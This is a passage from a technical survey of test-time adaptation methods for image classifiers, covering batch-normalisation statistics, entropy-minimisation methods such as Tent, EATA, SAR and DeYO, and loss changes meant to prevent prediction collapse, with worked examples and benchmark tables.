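Reducing the batch size from 64 to 10 lowers accuracy by about four points on average, and by three to five on every benchmark. On the corruption benchmarks, the gain over the source model is much larger than this loss. On ImageNet-R the loss cancels the whole gain, and on DomainNet-126 the method is less accurate than the source model at both batch sizes. A sketch probably differs from a photograph in much more than the mean and variance of each channel, so correcting these statistics helps little there, while errors in estimating them reduce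 accuracy as much as elsewhere.

### Batches with only one class

A large batch does not help if all its images belong to the same class. For example, a channel that responds to whiskers might have an average response of 8 for cats and 2 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. In a batch that is half cats and half dogs, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is √(1 + 9), or 3.16. The average cat is then standardised to +0.95 and the average dog to −0.95, which separates them well.

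Now suppose that a camera in a cattery supplies a batch containing only cats. Their responses have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, so the average cat gets 0. A cat with a response of 7 gets −1, which is lower than the average dog's value in the mixed batch. Standardising has subtracted the part of the response that distinguished cats from dogs and magnified the differences between individual cats. This is close to the reverse of collapse, because the layer pushes apart the features of images that share a class.

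In *NOTE*, Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022) showed how much this reduces accuracy. They tested an 18-layer network on severity-5 corruptions, using batches of 64 from either shuffled streams or streams in which images of the same class tend to arrive together. For ImageNet-C they sorted the images by class, so a batch held two or three of the 1,000 classes.

| Benchmark | Source model | Test-batch statistics, shuffled stream | Test-batch statistics, correlated stream | NOTE, correlated stream |
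|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 57.7% | 78.4% | 26.6% | 78.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 33.4% | 53.4% | 35.0% | 53.0% |
| ImageNet-C | 13.9% | 24.0% | 3.1% | 19.4% |

On CIFAR-10-C, recomputing the statistics from test batches raised accuracy by 21 points on the shuffled stream but lowered it by 31 points on the correlated one. The same happens on real video. On driving footage with artificial rain, accuracy fell from 87.7% with the source model to 64.6% with test-batch statistics.

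A change in class frequencies can do harm even without such runs. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (2026) describes networks trained on one collection of diseased leaves and tested on others with a different mix of diseases. Recomputing the statistics on the new collection made the classifiers worse, and the harm tended to grow with the shift in class frequencies (rank correlation 0.62). The deepest of the three networks, with about 53 batch-normalisation layers, got worse by the most. This is consistent with the damage compounding from layer to layer, but a comparison of three different architectures is weak evidence about the effect of depth.

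Both problems remained in late 2026. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) points out that deployed models often receive images one at a time and in no helpful order, and presents a method designed to need no batch statistics.

### NOTE: correct only what is clearly wrong

Gong and colleagues' method, NOTE, corrects the stored statistics separately for each image, so the other images in the batch do not affect its prediction. In each channel, it compares the image's mean with the stored mean. Some difference is expected by chance. If the channel has L positions and a stored standard deviation of σ, the image's mean should typically lie within about σ/√L of the stored one. NOTE ignores any difference smaller than four times this amount, and subtracts that margin from larger differences before applying the rest. It treats the variance the same way.

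In the foggy-channel example, the stored mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, on a map of 64 positions. The expected chance difference is 2/8 = 0.25, and the margin is four times that, or 1. An image with a mean of 4.5 keeps the stored value. A foggy image with a mean of 3 differs by 2, so the layer moves its mean by 1, to 4. The variance hardly changes, from 4 to 3.85, because its margin is almost as large as the difference between the stored and image variances. A response of 4 now standardises to 0, compared with −0.5 under the stored statistics and +1 under the full correction. The margin therefore reduces the benefit of the correction, but it avoids erasing what makes each image distinctive.

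To recover more of the benefit, NOTE also moves the stored statistics slowly towards the test data, using a memory of 64 past images chosen to resemble a shuffled stream. Once the memory is full, a new image whose predicted class is not the largest in memory replaces a random image from the largest class. If its predicted class is already the largest, it replaces an image of that class with a probability equal to the number of images of that class in memory divided by the number seen so far. For example, if the largest class has 10 images in memory and 200 seen so far, its next image enters the memory 5% of the time. This keeps the sample spread evenly over the past.

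After every 64 test images, the method moves the stored statistics 1% of the way towards those of the memory and takes one entropy-minimising step on γ and β. At that rate, the original statistics still have about a fifth of the weight after the 10,000 images of one CIFAR-10-C condition.

On correlated CIFAR-10-C, the per-image correction alone reached 75.4%, the memory alone 72.5%, and both together 78.9%. Balancing the memory by class mattered less than having a memory at all. A memory that sampled evenly over time but ignored class scored 79.5% on CIFAR-10-C and 51.8% on CIFAR-100-C, where the balanced one scored 53.0%. On the rainy driving footage, NOTE reached 89.1%, but its gain over the source model was smaller than the variation between runs. A practical drawback is that Gong and colleagues put the new layers into the network before training it, so their source model was not an off-the-shelf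 classifier.

### RoTTA: slow statistics from a balanced memory

Gong and colleagues tested NOTE on streams with correlated classes, but it had more trouble when the corruption also kept changing. *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* (Yuan, Xie and Li, 2023) combined the two conditions. On CIFAR-100-C, NOTE's accuracy was 54.3% on the first corruption and 1.8% on the last, close to the 1% it would get by always predicting the same class. Protecting the statistics did not stop the weights that NOTE trained with the entropy loss from degrading.

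Yuan and colleagues' method, RoTTA, uses one set of statistics for all images. These start at the source values, and each update moves them 5% of the way towards the statistics of a 64-image memory, so the weight of the source values halves after about 14 updates. Predictions always use these slowly changing statistics rather than those of the incoming batch.

The memory divides its places equally among the predicted classes. Each image's score is its entropy, as a fraction of the maximum, plus an age term that rises from 0.5 towards 1. A new image replaces the highest-scoring candidate for removal if its own score is lower. For example, a new image with 30% of the maximum entropy scores 0.80. A stored image with 5% entropy that arrived 64 images ago scores 0.78 and stays. After another 64 images it scores 0.93, and a new image like the first would replace it. The rule therefore tends to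 keep recent and confident images, and a very confident one can stay a little longer.

On the changing, correlated CIFAR-10-C stream, the source model reached 56.5% accuracy, test-batch statistics 24.8%, NOTE 68.9% and RoTTA 74.8%. Yuan and colleagues then removed RoTTA's components one at a time. Replacing its slowly updated statistics with ordinary test-batch statistics reduced accuracy to 24.6%, no better than test-batch statistics alone. Removing its memory reduced accuracy to 52.9%.

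If a class stops appearing, its images can stay in the memory long after the weather has changed. For this reason, *BP-TTA* (2026) criticises RoTTA, whose batches come only from memory and so lag behind when conditions change often. *BP-TTA* instead starts from the incoming batch, removes surplus images of the most common classes and fills the gaps from memory. A memory with 64 places is also too small to hold one image of each class in CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

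Both NOTE and RoTTA sort their memories by predicted class, since they have no true labels. A biased model therefore stores a biased sample, so its predictions affect the statistics, which doesn't happen with simple recomputation. RoTTA also trains γ and β on targets from a slowly changing teacher, so it can still accumulate errors. On the long CCC run, it scored 1.1%, against 27.3% for test-batch statistics alone.

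### Networks without batch normalisation

Networks with group or layer normalisation have no stored statistics to replace, so they gain nothing from this step. These include most vision transformers, which use layer normalisation, and newer convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt.

These layers do not make the same correction by themselves either. Layer normalisation takes one mean over all the channels of an image, so if fog lowers one channel by 2 and raises another by 2, the mean does not change and both shifts remain. Schneider and colleagues found that, on ImageNet-C, 50-, 101- and 152-layer networks with group normalisation did better than those with batch normalisation using stored statistics, but worse than those with batch normalisation using test statistics. They concluded that networks without batch normalisation undergo the same shift, but in a place where it is harder to correct.

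The ranking reverses when a batch's statistics are unreliable. On the shuffled mixture of corruptions, the group-normalised network scored 42.7%, compared with 39.1% for the batch-normalised network using test statistics. However, adapting a group-normalised network means training some of its weights, which requires a loss function.

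## Entropy minimisation: limiting which weights move and which images count

Tent, by Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, uses entropy as its only loss. It can adapt any classifier that outputs probabilities and has computable gradients, without changing the original training.

### Tent step by step

Tent first discards the stored normalisation statistics and makes the affine parameters γ and β of every normalisation layer trainable. All other weights stay frozen. It then repeats four steps for each batch of test images:

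1. Run the images through the network, with each batch-normalisation layer computing its mean and variance from the batch.
2. Output the predictions, which count towards the score.
3. Compute the entropy of each prediction and average it over the batch.
4. Take one gradient step on γ and β to lower that average.

Tent is fast because it needs only one forward pass and one gradient computation per image. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) timed it at 110 seconds for 50,000 images on one graphics card. Test-time training, which makes 20 altered copies of each image, took 3,600 seconds.

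The gradient step has a different effect from recomputing the statistics. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues compared the features of noisy images with those of the same images without noise. Recomputing the statistics brought the noisy images' features closer to the clean ones. Tent moved them further away, but closer to the features of a network that had adapted using the true labels.

### Few trainable weights and a shared step

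One of Tent's two safeguards against collapse is that it trains only γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the weights and can only rescale or shift existing channels. Since the weights are the model's only record of its training data, changing many of them could destroy what it has learned. When Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues updated all the weights, the adapted model never beat the source model. When they updated only the last layer, accuracy improved at first and then declined.

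Training so few weights is cautious but not always the best choice. On VisDA-C, which tests transfer from computer-rendered objects to real photographs, the source model scored 43.9% and Tent 54.4%. Updating every layer except the final classifier raised the score to 60.4%. Training few weights also does not rule out collapse, because a few shifts β can move all images towards the same class, as the single bias did in the four-image example.

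The other safeguard is that all the images in a batch share one update. The entropy of a single image can be minimised trivially by giving all the probability to the class that is already most probable. When a batch contains many classes, its images push the weights in different directions, and much of the push towards any one class cancels. A shuffled ImageNet batch of 64 images contains about 62 classes.

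A batch with one dominant class removes this protection. In the four-image example, removing the dog image would raise the average push towards "cat" from 0.102 to 0.175, because nothing would oppose it. The protection depends on the balance of the predictions, not of the true labels. In the fog test of Nielen and colleagues, the source model classified 25.5% of the images as geysers, so about 16 images in a typical shuffled batch of 64 push towards "geyser", while most other classes have no image pushing towards them.

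Niu and colleagues tested Tent in the extreme case, on severity-5 ImageNet-C images sorted by class. With batch normalisation, its accuracy was 2.1%, against 18.0% for the source model, because the biased statistics and the biased gradient both lower accuracy. Group normalisation avoids the biased statistics, but Tent still scored 22.0%, against 30.6% for the source model. Tent raised a vision transformer's average accuracy from 29.9% to 47.3%, but lowered its accuracy on shot noise from 6.7% to 1.4%. A biased batch therefore makes collapse more likely but not certain. The vision transformer also reached 47.7% when images arrived one at a time in shuffled order. Its weights carry over from image to image, so opposing gradients can cancel across successive steps as they do within a batch.

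### Tent's results

In early tests, Tent averaged 56.0% accuracy over the five severity levels of ImageNet-C, compared with 50.1% from recomputing statistics alone and 52.6% for the best competing method, which changed the training and used extra images. Tent also raised the accuracy of a network trained on photographs of house numbers and tested on handwritten digits from 81.8% to 90.0% after one pass through the test set.

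In the opposite direction, from handwritten digits to house numbers, Tent lowered accuracy from the source model's 28.7% to 20.2%. A method that also used the labelled training images reached 61.3%. Making a model more confident is unlikely to help when it is wrong on about seven images out of ten.

Wang, Fink and colleagues found another failure in continual adaptation when they ran Tent through the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100-C at severity 5, with 10,000 images of each, without resetting the model.

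| Corruption (place in the sequence) | Source model | Test-batch statistics | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise (1) | 27.0% | 57.9% | 62.8% |
| Impulse noise (3) | 60.6% | 57.3% | 58.3% |
| Defocus blur (4) | 70.7% | 72.4% | 62.1% |
| Snow (8) | 60.5% | 65.1% | 41.6% |
| Fog (10) | 49.7% | 58.5% | 28.9% |
| JPEG compression (15) | 58.8% | 58.8% | 9.6% |
| Average of all 15 | 53.6% | 64.6% | 39.1% |

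Tent was more accurate than test-batch statistics for the first 30,000 images and less accurate after that. Its final accuracy of 9.6% is well above the 1% that always predicting the same class would give, so the model was predicting several classes for at least part of the last corruption.

Tent's accuracy still declined when the corruptions changed more gently. In a CIFAR-10-C sequence where severity rose and fell gradually, Tent scored 69.3%, compared with 75.2% for the source model and 86.3% for test-batch statistics. On ImageNet-C, however, Tent scored higher than test-batch statistics over ten different orders of the corruptions, 33.5% to 27.9%.

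*Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a much worse result for Tent on the same benchmark. After three corruption types without a reset, Tent's accuracy fell rapidly, eventually to zero, on both corrupted and clean images. The longer stream probably explains the difference, since this test used all 50,000 images of each corruption and many continual tests use 5,000.

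### EATA: drop uncertain and repetitive images

Niu and colleagues proposed EATA in the same 2022 paper. EATA keeps Tent's loss and trainable parameters but chooses which images contribute to the gradient. They had taken images with moderate Gaussian noise, sorted them by entropy, and adapted on different portions. Adapting on low-entropy images helped most, and adding those with very high entropy reduced accuracy.

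EATA's entropy filter needs only the prediction for each image. It gives an image with entropy H the weight

w = exp(E₀ − H) if H < E₀, and 0 otherwise.

The threshold E₀ is 0.4 ln C, where C is the number of classes. For ImageNet it is 2.76. An image with an entropy of 3 therefore does not count, one with an entropy of 2.7 has a weight of 1.07, and one with an entropy of 1 has a weight of 5.8.

A further filter in EATA removes images whose predictions resemble those the model recently adapted on. EATA keeps a running average m of the predictions used for adaptation, and each batch moves m 10% of the way towards that batch's average. An image counts only if the cosine similarity between its prediction and m (1 when they point in the same direction) is below a threshold ε.

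For example, suppose a ten-class model has been predicting every class equally often, so each entry of m is 0.1. A fully confident "cat" prediction then has a similarity of 0.32 to m, which is below the CIFAR-10 threshold of 0.4, and the image counts. If cats instead make up 20% of m and the other classes share the rest evenly, the similarity rises to 0.60 and the filter drops the image. A confident "dog" has a similarity of 0.27 and stays. Niu and colleagues introduced this filter to save computation, but it also counters prediction bias by dropping images from over-represented classes. Once the filter has excluded a class for some time, its share of m falls and its images count again.

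On severe Gaussian noise, EATA's entropy filter raised accuracy from Tent's 28.4% to 34.3%, and adding its similarity filter raised it to 35.0%. The number of images that needed a gradient fell from 50,000 to 26,694 and then to 19,121. Over all 15 corruptions at severity 5, the two filters together averaged 48.1%, against 42.6% for Tent and 33.5% for test-batch statistics. EATA also penalises changes to important weights to preserve accuracy on clean images, which made little difference to these scores.

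The filters cannot repair bad batch statistics because they examine predictions that the network has already made using those statistics. With one image per batch, both Tent and EATA's filters scored 0.1% accuracy on a batch-normalised network. When Niu and colleagues processed each new image together with a window of recent ones, 64 in all, accuracy rose to 32.4%. On the images sorted by class, the full EATA method scored 0.9%, even lower than Tent.

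### SAR: a filter and a more careful step

Niu and colleagues proposed SAR in 2023 for networks with group or layer normalisation. They blamed collapse on images with large gradients, so SAR is designed to limit the influence of those images.

Capping the size of the gradient worked poorly as a remedy. On a vision transformer under shot noise, a tight cap barely improved on the source model, and a looser one did not prevent collapse. The right cap also depends on the model and the type of corruption. SAR filters images by entropy instead, because entropy has a known range, from 0 to ln C. It uses the same threshold as EATA, 0.4 ln C, but weights all images below it equally.

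Some images with low entropy still have large gradients. To make the model less sensitive to them, SAR replaces the entropy of the remaining images with the worst entropy found near the current weights:

min over θ of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of H(x; θ + ε) ].

Here ε is a small change to the trainable weights and ρ, set to 0.05, limits its size. The inner maximum is the highest entropy that any change within this limit can produce. Minimising it favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the entropy, over narrow dips.

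Solving the inner problem exactly would be slow, so SAR approximates it. It computes the entropy gradient g at the current weights θ and moves them a distance ρ in the direction that raises entropy fastest, to θ + ρg/‖g‖. It then computes a new gradient there, returns to θ and updates the weights with the new gradient.

In the four-image example, SAR only slightly slows the growth of the shared bias towards "cat". Entropy rises fastest when the bias moves away from "cat", so SAR would compute its gradient at a bias of −0.05, which gives a push of 0.096 instead of 0.102. A real network has thousands of trainable parameters, so the effect there can be larger.

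SAR also has a recovery rule, which keeps a running average of the entropy loss and restores the original γ and β if it falls below a small value e₀, since a collapsed model's predictions have almost no entropy. Niu and colleagues added these parts one by one, again with the images sorted by class and at severity 5.

| Network and corruption | Source model | Entropy loss only | + filter | + sharpness-aware step | + recovery rule |
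|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group norm, average of 15 | 30.6% | 24.6% | 31.7% | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| Group norm, fog | 33.6% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 49.3% | 49.0% |
| Group norm, elastic distortion | 18.7% | 8.2% | 8.3% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| Vision transformer, average of 15 | 29.9% | 47.6% | 53.1% | 54.5% | 58.2% |
| Vision transformer, shot noise | 6.7% | 1.9% | 35.7% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| Vision transformer, snow | 15.8% | 10.1% | 13.3% | 19.7% | 49.1% |

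Each part prevented a failure that the earlier parts had not. The filter prevented failure in the transformer on shot noise, the sharpness-aware step in the group-normalised network on fog, and the recovery rule in the transformer on snow. None of them helped the group-normalised network on elastic distortion, where SAR scored half as much as the source model. The recovery rule triggers only when entropy is very low, so it can miss a model that has become much worse but whose predictions are still fairly uncertain.

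SAR's additional gradient computation can nearly double the run time. On a vision transformer, Chen and colleagues measured 382 seconds for SAR and 193 for Tent. Niu and colleagues measured a smaller difference on the group-normalised network under severe noise, 115 seconds against 110, probably because the filter left few images to process.

### DeYO: does the prediction depend on shape?

*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) questioned whether confident predictions are safe to learn from. It used Waterbirds, a dataset where the task is to tell two types of bird apart. Each type mostly appears against its own kind of background in training, so the background can mislead the classifier. In the worst-performing combination of bird and background, the quarter of images with the lowest entropy had the lowest accuracy. Heat maps indicated that the classifier relied more on the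 background when it was confident and wrong, and more on the bird when it was confident and right.

A linear classifier shows why such images do harm. Let the classes be +1 and −1, let v(x) be the list of an image's features, and let the logit be θ · v(x). With ŷ as the predicted class, an entropy step adds a positive multiple of ŷ v(x) to θ, because it pushes the logit further in the direction that it already favours. The gap between the two classes' average logits is θ · (μ₊ − μ₋), where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average features of each class in the test data. The step therefore changes the gap by a positive multiple of

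ŷ v(x) · (μ₊ − μ₋).

If this number is negative, the update brings the classes closer together, and the image is harmful.

Suppose there are two features, shape and background, and water birds are class +1. In the test images, water birds average 0.8 for shape and 0.2 for background, while land birds average 0.3 and 0.7, because most backgrounds are now misleading. Subtracting the land bird averages from the water bird averages gives (0.5, −0.5). If the model calls an image with features (0.9, 0.3) a water bird, the dot product with this difference is +0.3, so adapting on the image helps. For an image with features (0.3, 0.9) and the same prediction, the dot product is −0.3, so adapting on it harms. If the classifier gives both features equal weight, the two images have the same logit and therefore the same entropy, so no entropy threshold can separate them.

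DeYO (Destroy Your Object) adds a test of whether a prediction relies on the object's shape. It destroys that shape, for example by cutting the image into tiles and shuffling them, then runs the altered image through the network and measures how far the probability of the originally predicted class drops. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the model was probably relying on shape, but if it falls only to 0.85, the model was probably using the background, colour or texture.

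DeYO counts an image only if its entropy is low and the probability of its predicted class drops sharply when the object's shape is destroyed. It gives more weight to images that do best on both measures. Users must therefore choose an entropy threshold, a threshold for the drop and a way to destroy shape. The additional pass through the network also takes time. Chen and colleagues measured 280 seconds for DeYO and 193 for Tent.

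Earlier entropy methods did worse than the source model on the worst group in Waterbirds, but DeYO did better. DeYO's test relies on shape being a reliable guide to the class, which is reasonable for birds but less clearly so for tissue samples, where texture may matter more.

### Images that pass the filters can still cause collapse

In the SAR experiments on fog, the entropy filter alone left accuracy at 2.4%, about the same as with no filter. This supports the objection of Chen and colleagues that the images that pass the filter can still lead a model to predict the same class for every image.

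An entropy filter also weakens as a collapse proceeds, because entropy falls as the model settles on one answer and more images pass the threshold. In a complete collapse, all of them pass. EATA's similarity filter and DeYO's shape test would instead drop every image once the model predicts "geyser" for everything, because each prediction matches the running average and does not change when the object's shape is destroyed. That stops the updates but leaves the model collapsed, because neither filter restores earlier weights.

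When Chen and colleagues adapted models only on misclassified images, the unadapted source model averaged 29.0% accuracy and Tent 21.7%. SAR averaged 33.8% and EATA 33.5%, so their safeguards did help. DeYO averaged 29.8%, barely above the source model, and did worse than it in 12 of 20 combinations of network and corruption group.

They also compared the methods in a more ordinary setting, with five networks (a group-normalised convolutional network, two sizes of vision transformer, ConvNeXt-Tiny and Swin-Tiny) and four groups of severity-5 corruptions, giving 20 combinations for each order of the images.

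| Method | Shuffled images: average | Shuffled images: below source | Sorted by class: average | Sorted by class: below source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 29.0% | – | 29.0% | – |
| Tent | 33.5% | 8 of 20 | 30.9% | 12 of 20 |
| SAR | 38.0% | 4 of 20 | 38.8% | 5 of 20 |
| EATA | 47.5% | 0 of 20 | 40.7% | 1 of 20 |
| DeYO | 43.5% | 4 of 20 | 43.1% | 4 of 20 |

Filtering and the changes that accompany it clearly improve on Tent. All three methods have higher averages in both settings and fall below the source model less often. But they can still fail severely. On a small vision transformer under noise, DeYO scored 0.2% with shuffled images, while the source model scored 1.8%. EATA looks the most dependable, but it also uses a weight penalty, and without that penalty it collapses on the long CCC stream despite its filters.

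### Thresholds that do not transfer

EATA and SAR scale their entropy threshold by the logarithm of the number of classes, but the threshold is still stricter when there are fewer classes. With 1,000 classes, a prediction split evenly between 15 of them has an entropy of 2.71 and passes. With two classes, the threshold is 0.28, so a prediction of 90% for one class fails with an entropy of 0.33, and the model must be about 92% confident before an image is used for adaptation.

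SAR's recovery rule has a similar problem. A two-class model that assigns 95% probability to every prediction has an average entropy of only 0.2, whether or not it has collapsed. A reset threshold e₀ that suits 1,000 classes could therefore make SAR repeatedly reset a healthy two-class model.

Nielen and colleagues tested SAR and DeYO on medical images, where most of the tasks have two classes. They measured balanced accuracy, averaged over the training and test sources. SAR did not change the scores of a group-normalised network on three of four datasets, or those of a vision transformer on any of the four. SAR's thresholds may be the reason, but they did not test this. DeYO raised the group-normalised network's score from 87.4% to 92.7% on breast tissue from different hospitals, but lowered it from 86.6% to 76.1% on tumour tissue from different organs. DeYO could not run on three-dimensional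 brain scans because its image alterations work only on two-dimensional images.

EATA's similarity threshold also varies by dataset, from 0.4 for CIFAR-10 to 0.05 for ImageNet. When Niu and colleagues varied the entropy threshold on Gaussian noise, values between 0.4 and 0.5 times ln C worked well. Lower values left too few images to learn from, and higher values let in harmful images. They found this range using the true labels. Someone adapting a model in use doesn't have those labels, so they can only borrow a setting from a benchmark without knowing whether it fits.

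*Adapt in the Wild* (2025), by the team that developed SAR, criticises earlier methods, including the team's own, for looking only at the model's outputs. It reports that under severe corruption, a measure of bias in the features starts to grow faster early in adaptation, while the collapse is still developing. The new method keeps SAR's filter and sharpness-aware step and adds two penalties on the features to the loss. In a continual test with unbalanced classes, it improved on SAR by 21.9 points with a group-normalised network.

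## Changing the entropy loss to discourage constant predictions

Filters leave a constant, fully confident prediction as a minimum of the entropy loss. Other methods change the loss itself. Such a change can guard against collapse by ensuring that the constant prediction no longer has the lowest possible loss, or by steering gradient descent away from it even if it remains a minimum.

On the four images with margins of 2, 1, 0.5 and −0.5, plain entropy minimisation moves the shared bias by +0.102 in the first step and misclassifies the dog after the fifth step.

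### Rewarding a spread of predictions

Liang, Hu and Feng (2020) added a reward for varied predictions in SHOT, a method that adapts a classifier offline, with several passes through the unlabelled test images. For a batch of B images, the relevant part of its loss is

L = (1/B) Σ_i H(p_i) − H(p̄), where p̄ = (1/B) Σ_i p_i.

The sum is the usual average entropy. The diversity term H(p̄) is the entropy of the average prediction, which is high when the model predicts different classes for the images in a batch.

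A constant, fully confident output makes both the average entropy and the entropy of the average prediction zero, so L = 0. Confident predictions spread evenly over K classes give L = −log K, which is −0.69 for two classes and −6.9 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. L is never above zero, because the average entropy can't exceed the entropy of the average prediction. The constant output therefore has the highest possible loss under L, whereas it has the lowest possible loss when only the average entropy is minimized.

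In the four-image example, the average probability of "cat" is 0.653. The diversity term lowers the bias by 0.122, which is the log-odds of that average (0.632) times the average of p(1 − p) (0.193). The entropy term still raises the bias by 0.102, so the net first step is −0.020, away from the majority answer.

The diversity term can keep a model from collapsing, but it can't reverse a complete collapse, because its gradient, like that of entropy, is zero when the model's predictions are fully certain.

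Mummadi and colleagues (2021) proposed the soft likelihood ratio loss because entropy has a related weakness: its gradient fades as predictions become confident. Their loss for one image is

L = −Σ_c p_c log(p_c / (1 − p_c)).

With two classes and a margin of m, the soft likelihood ratio loss equals −(2p − 1)m. At a margin of 5, where the model is 99.3% confident (p = 0.993), the slope of this loss is 1.05, compared with 0.033 for the entropy loss, so confident images still contribute to the update.

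On its own, this loss pushes the model toward collapse more strongly than entropy does. It has no minimum and keeps falling as the margins grow, whether or not the predictions are right. In the four-image example, it moves the bias by +0.509 in the first step, five times as far as entropy does. Chen and colleagues ran it alone on a vision transformer, with severity-5 images sorted by class, and it scored 44.0%, compared with 47.3% for Tent.

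Mummadi and colleagues paired their confidence loss with a diversity term, the divergence between the average prediction and a uniform distribution over the classes, and computed that average over many batches. At any given level of confidence, the total loss is log K higher for constant predictions than for balanced ones, where K is the number of classes. But the diversity term cannot exceed log K, while the confidence loss has no lower limit, so a model that always predicts the same class can still lower the total loss by becoming more confident.

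### Weighting images by how often their class is predicted

Nielen and colleagues named their reweighted entropy loss Distribution Shift Bias Reduction, or DSBR. It divides each image's entropy by the frequency P of its predicted class ŷ:

L = (1/B) Σ_i H(p_i) / (K · P(ŷ_i)).

In the fog test, where the source model classified 25.5% of images as geysers, each of those images gets a weight of about 0.004. An image from a class with a predicted share of 0.1% gets a weight of 1. Every predicted class then has the same total weight, however many images the model assigns to it.

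With three cats and one dog, each cat gets a weight of 0.67 and the dog gets 2. This reduces the first step from +0.102 to +0.029. Unlike the diversity term, DSBR doesn't push towards an even split, and here it only slows the drift: the bias misclassifies the dog after the tenth step instead of the fifth. Once the model classifies all four images as cats, no image gets the larger weight and the loss is half the average entropy. A constant, fully confident output still has the minimum DSBR loss of zero, so the protection comes from changing the path that training takes.

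A batch of 64 images can't show how often a model predicts each of 1,000 classes. DSBR therefore keeps a running estimate:

P_new(k) = α P_old(k) + (1 − α) · (share of the batch predicted as class k),

starting from 1/K for every class. With the default α of 0.9, the estimate reflects roughly the last ten batches, or 640 images, which is fewer than one per ImageNet class. Nielen and colleagues therefore also tried 0.99, which covers roughly 6,400 images. The running average has a cost in the four-image example. It starts from an even split and has only reached 52.5% for "cat" after one batch, so the first step is +0.094, barely smaller than without weights.

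The running average matters most for very small batches. If a batch holds one image, its predicted class has a batch frequency of 1, so without the running average every image gets the same weight and DSBR becomes Tent with a smaller step. On the breast-tissue pair where Tent had collapsed (hospital 2 to hospital 5), the running average restored nearly the best accuracy even at a batch size of 1.

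The table gives the balanced accuracy and AUC of the final convolutional networks in the medical tests, averaged over the pairs of training and test sources. AUC measures ranking, and for two classes it is the probability that a random abnormal image gets a higher "abnormal" score than a random normal one.

| Dataset | Source model | Tent | DSBR | AUC, source model | AUC, Tent | AUC, DSBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
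| Breast tissue, different hospitals | 87.4% | 87.9% | 96.5% | 97.0% | 93.9% | 98.8% |
| Tumour tissue, different organs | 86.6% | 88.5% | 89.9% | 94.1% | 94.5% | 93.9% |
| Mammograms | 59.4% | 58.8% | 62.7% | 61.3% | 61.1% | 62.6% |
| Brain scans, three classes | 42.9% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 70.0% | 67.8% | 68.1% |

DSBR raised balanced accuracy by 4.2 points on average, compared with 0.8 for Tent. The gain was 2.6 points with vision transformers, and on the brain scans DSBR did slightly worse than the source model. Adaptation took about as long as with Tent.

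On breast tissue, the AUC column shows that DSBR mostly corrects a misplaced cut-off between the two classes. The source model already ranked tumour images above normal ones 97.0% of the time, though its balanced accuracy was only 87.4%, so the classes were still well separated for most hospital pairs. Nielen and colleagues regard merged clusters as the root cause, but merging would have lowered the AUC too. The average could still be this high if merging occurred in only a few pairs. On the mammograms, the source model ranked images poorly from the start, and rebalancing the loss could do little about that.

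DSBR also brought back some classes that the source model had almost stopped predicting because of corruption. Nielen and colleagues tracked ten such ImageNet classes. After adaptation, DSBR's predicted frequency was closer than Tent's to the true frequency for eight of them. African elephants, for example, made up 0.09% of the images but 0.00% of the source model's predictions, 0.01% of Tent's and 0.04% of DSBR's.

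### ZeroSiam: two outputs that have to agree

Self-supervised learning, which trains networks without labels, has a similar problem. A network trained to give matching features for two altered copies of an image can succeed by giving the same features for every image. Some methods prevent this by passing one copy through an extra layer and blocking the gradient through the other. ZeroSiam applies this asymmetry to entropy minimisation without altered images or a second pass through the network.

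The network computes an image's features z once, and the frozen classifier g then reads them in two ways. The target branch gives the ordinary prediction, p_r = softmax(g(z)). The online branch first passes the features through a small linear layer h, the predictor, to give p_o = softmax(g(h(z))). The loss is

L = H(p_o) + α D(p_o, p_r).

D is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions, which is zero when the two predictions agree and positive otherwise. A stop-gradient treats p_r as a constant, so only the online prediction moves towards the target in each update. The predictor starts as the identity function on the features and trains together with γ and β. The target branch produces the model's final predictions.

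Chen and colleagues argue that the predictor easily learns a simple shortcut, such as raising the score of one class for every image. It learns the shortcut first, which makes the two branches disagree, and the alignment term D then resists further movement in that direction.

They also write that the design rules out constant solutions as valid minima, but the loss doesn't support this. If both branches give "geyser" a probability of 1 for every image, the entropy and divergence are both zero. Neither can be negative, so this constant answer still minimizes the loss. Any protection must come from how training proceeds.

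The paper's theorem states that the online prediction's entropy stays above some positive minimum. Besides the usual smoothness conditions, the proof assumes that the target branch gives every class a probability of at least δ, which excludes a collapsed target from the start. It also requires α to be larger than the initial loss divided by −log(1 − (K − 1)δ), a lower bound on the entropy of such a target. Because the two branches start out identical, the initial loss equals the initial entropy, which can't be below that bound. So α must be greater than 1, whereas Chen and colleagues set it to exactly 1 in their main experiments. If the initial prediction gives 50% to one ImageNet class and spreads the rest evenly over the others, its entropy is 4.15 and the bound is at most 0.69, so α would have to be at least about 6.

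The four-image example shows how much the result depends on the predictor's learning rate. Suppose the predictor is a second bias, added only on the online branch. It receives the same gradient as the shared bias. If the two learn at the same rate, the alignment term stops the drift only when the shared bias has reached about 0.77, well past the 0.5 at which the model misclassifies the dog. If the predictor learns ten times as fast, the branches' predictions diverge much sooner, and the shared bias stops at about 0.04, where the model still classifies all four images correctly.

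Chen and colleagues used a predictor learning rate ten times the network's for three of their five networks, five times for another and the same rate for the fifth. On a group-normalised network with images sorted by class, accuracy was 14.3% with a frozen predictor, 51.4% at ten times the network's rate and 45.3% at forty times. They also propose choosing the rate without test data, by adapting the model to random noise at several rates and picking the one that changes the entropy of its predictions least. This method gives no usable signal for some architectures.

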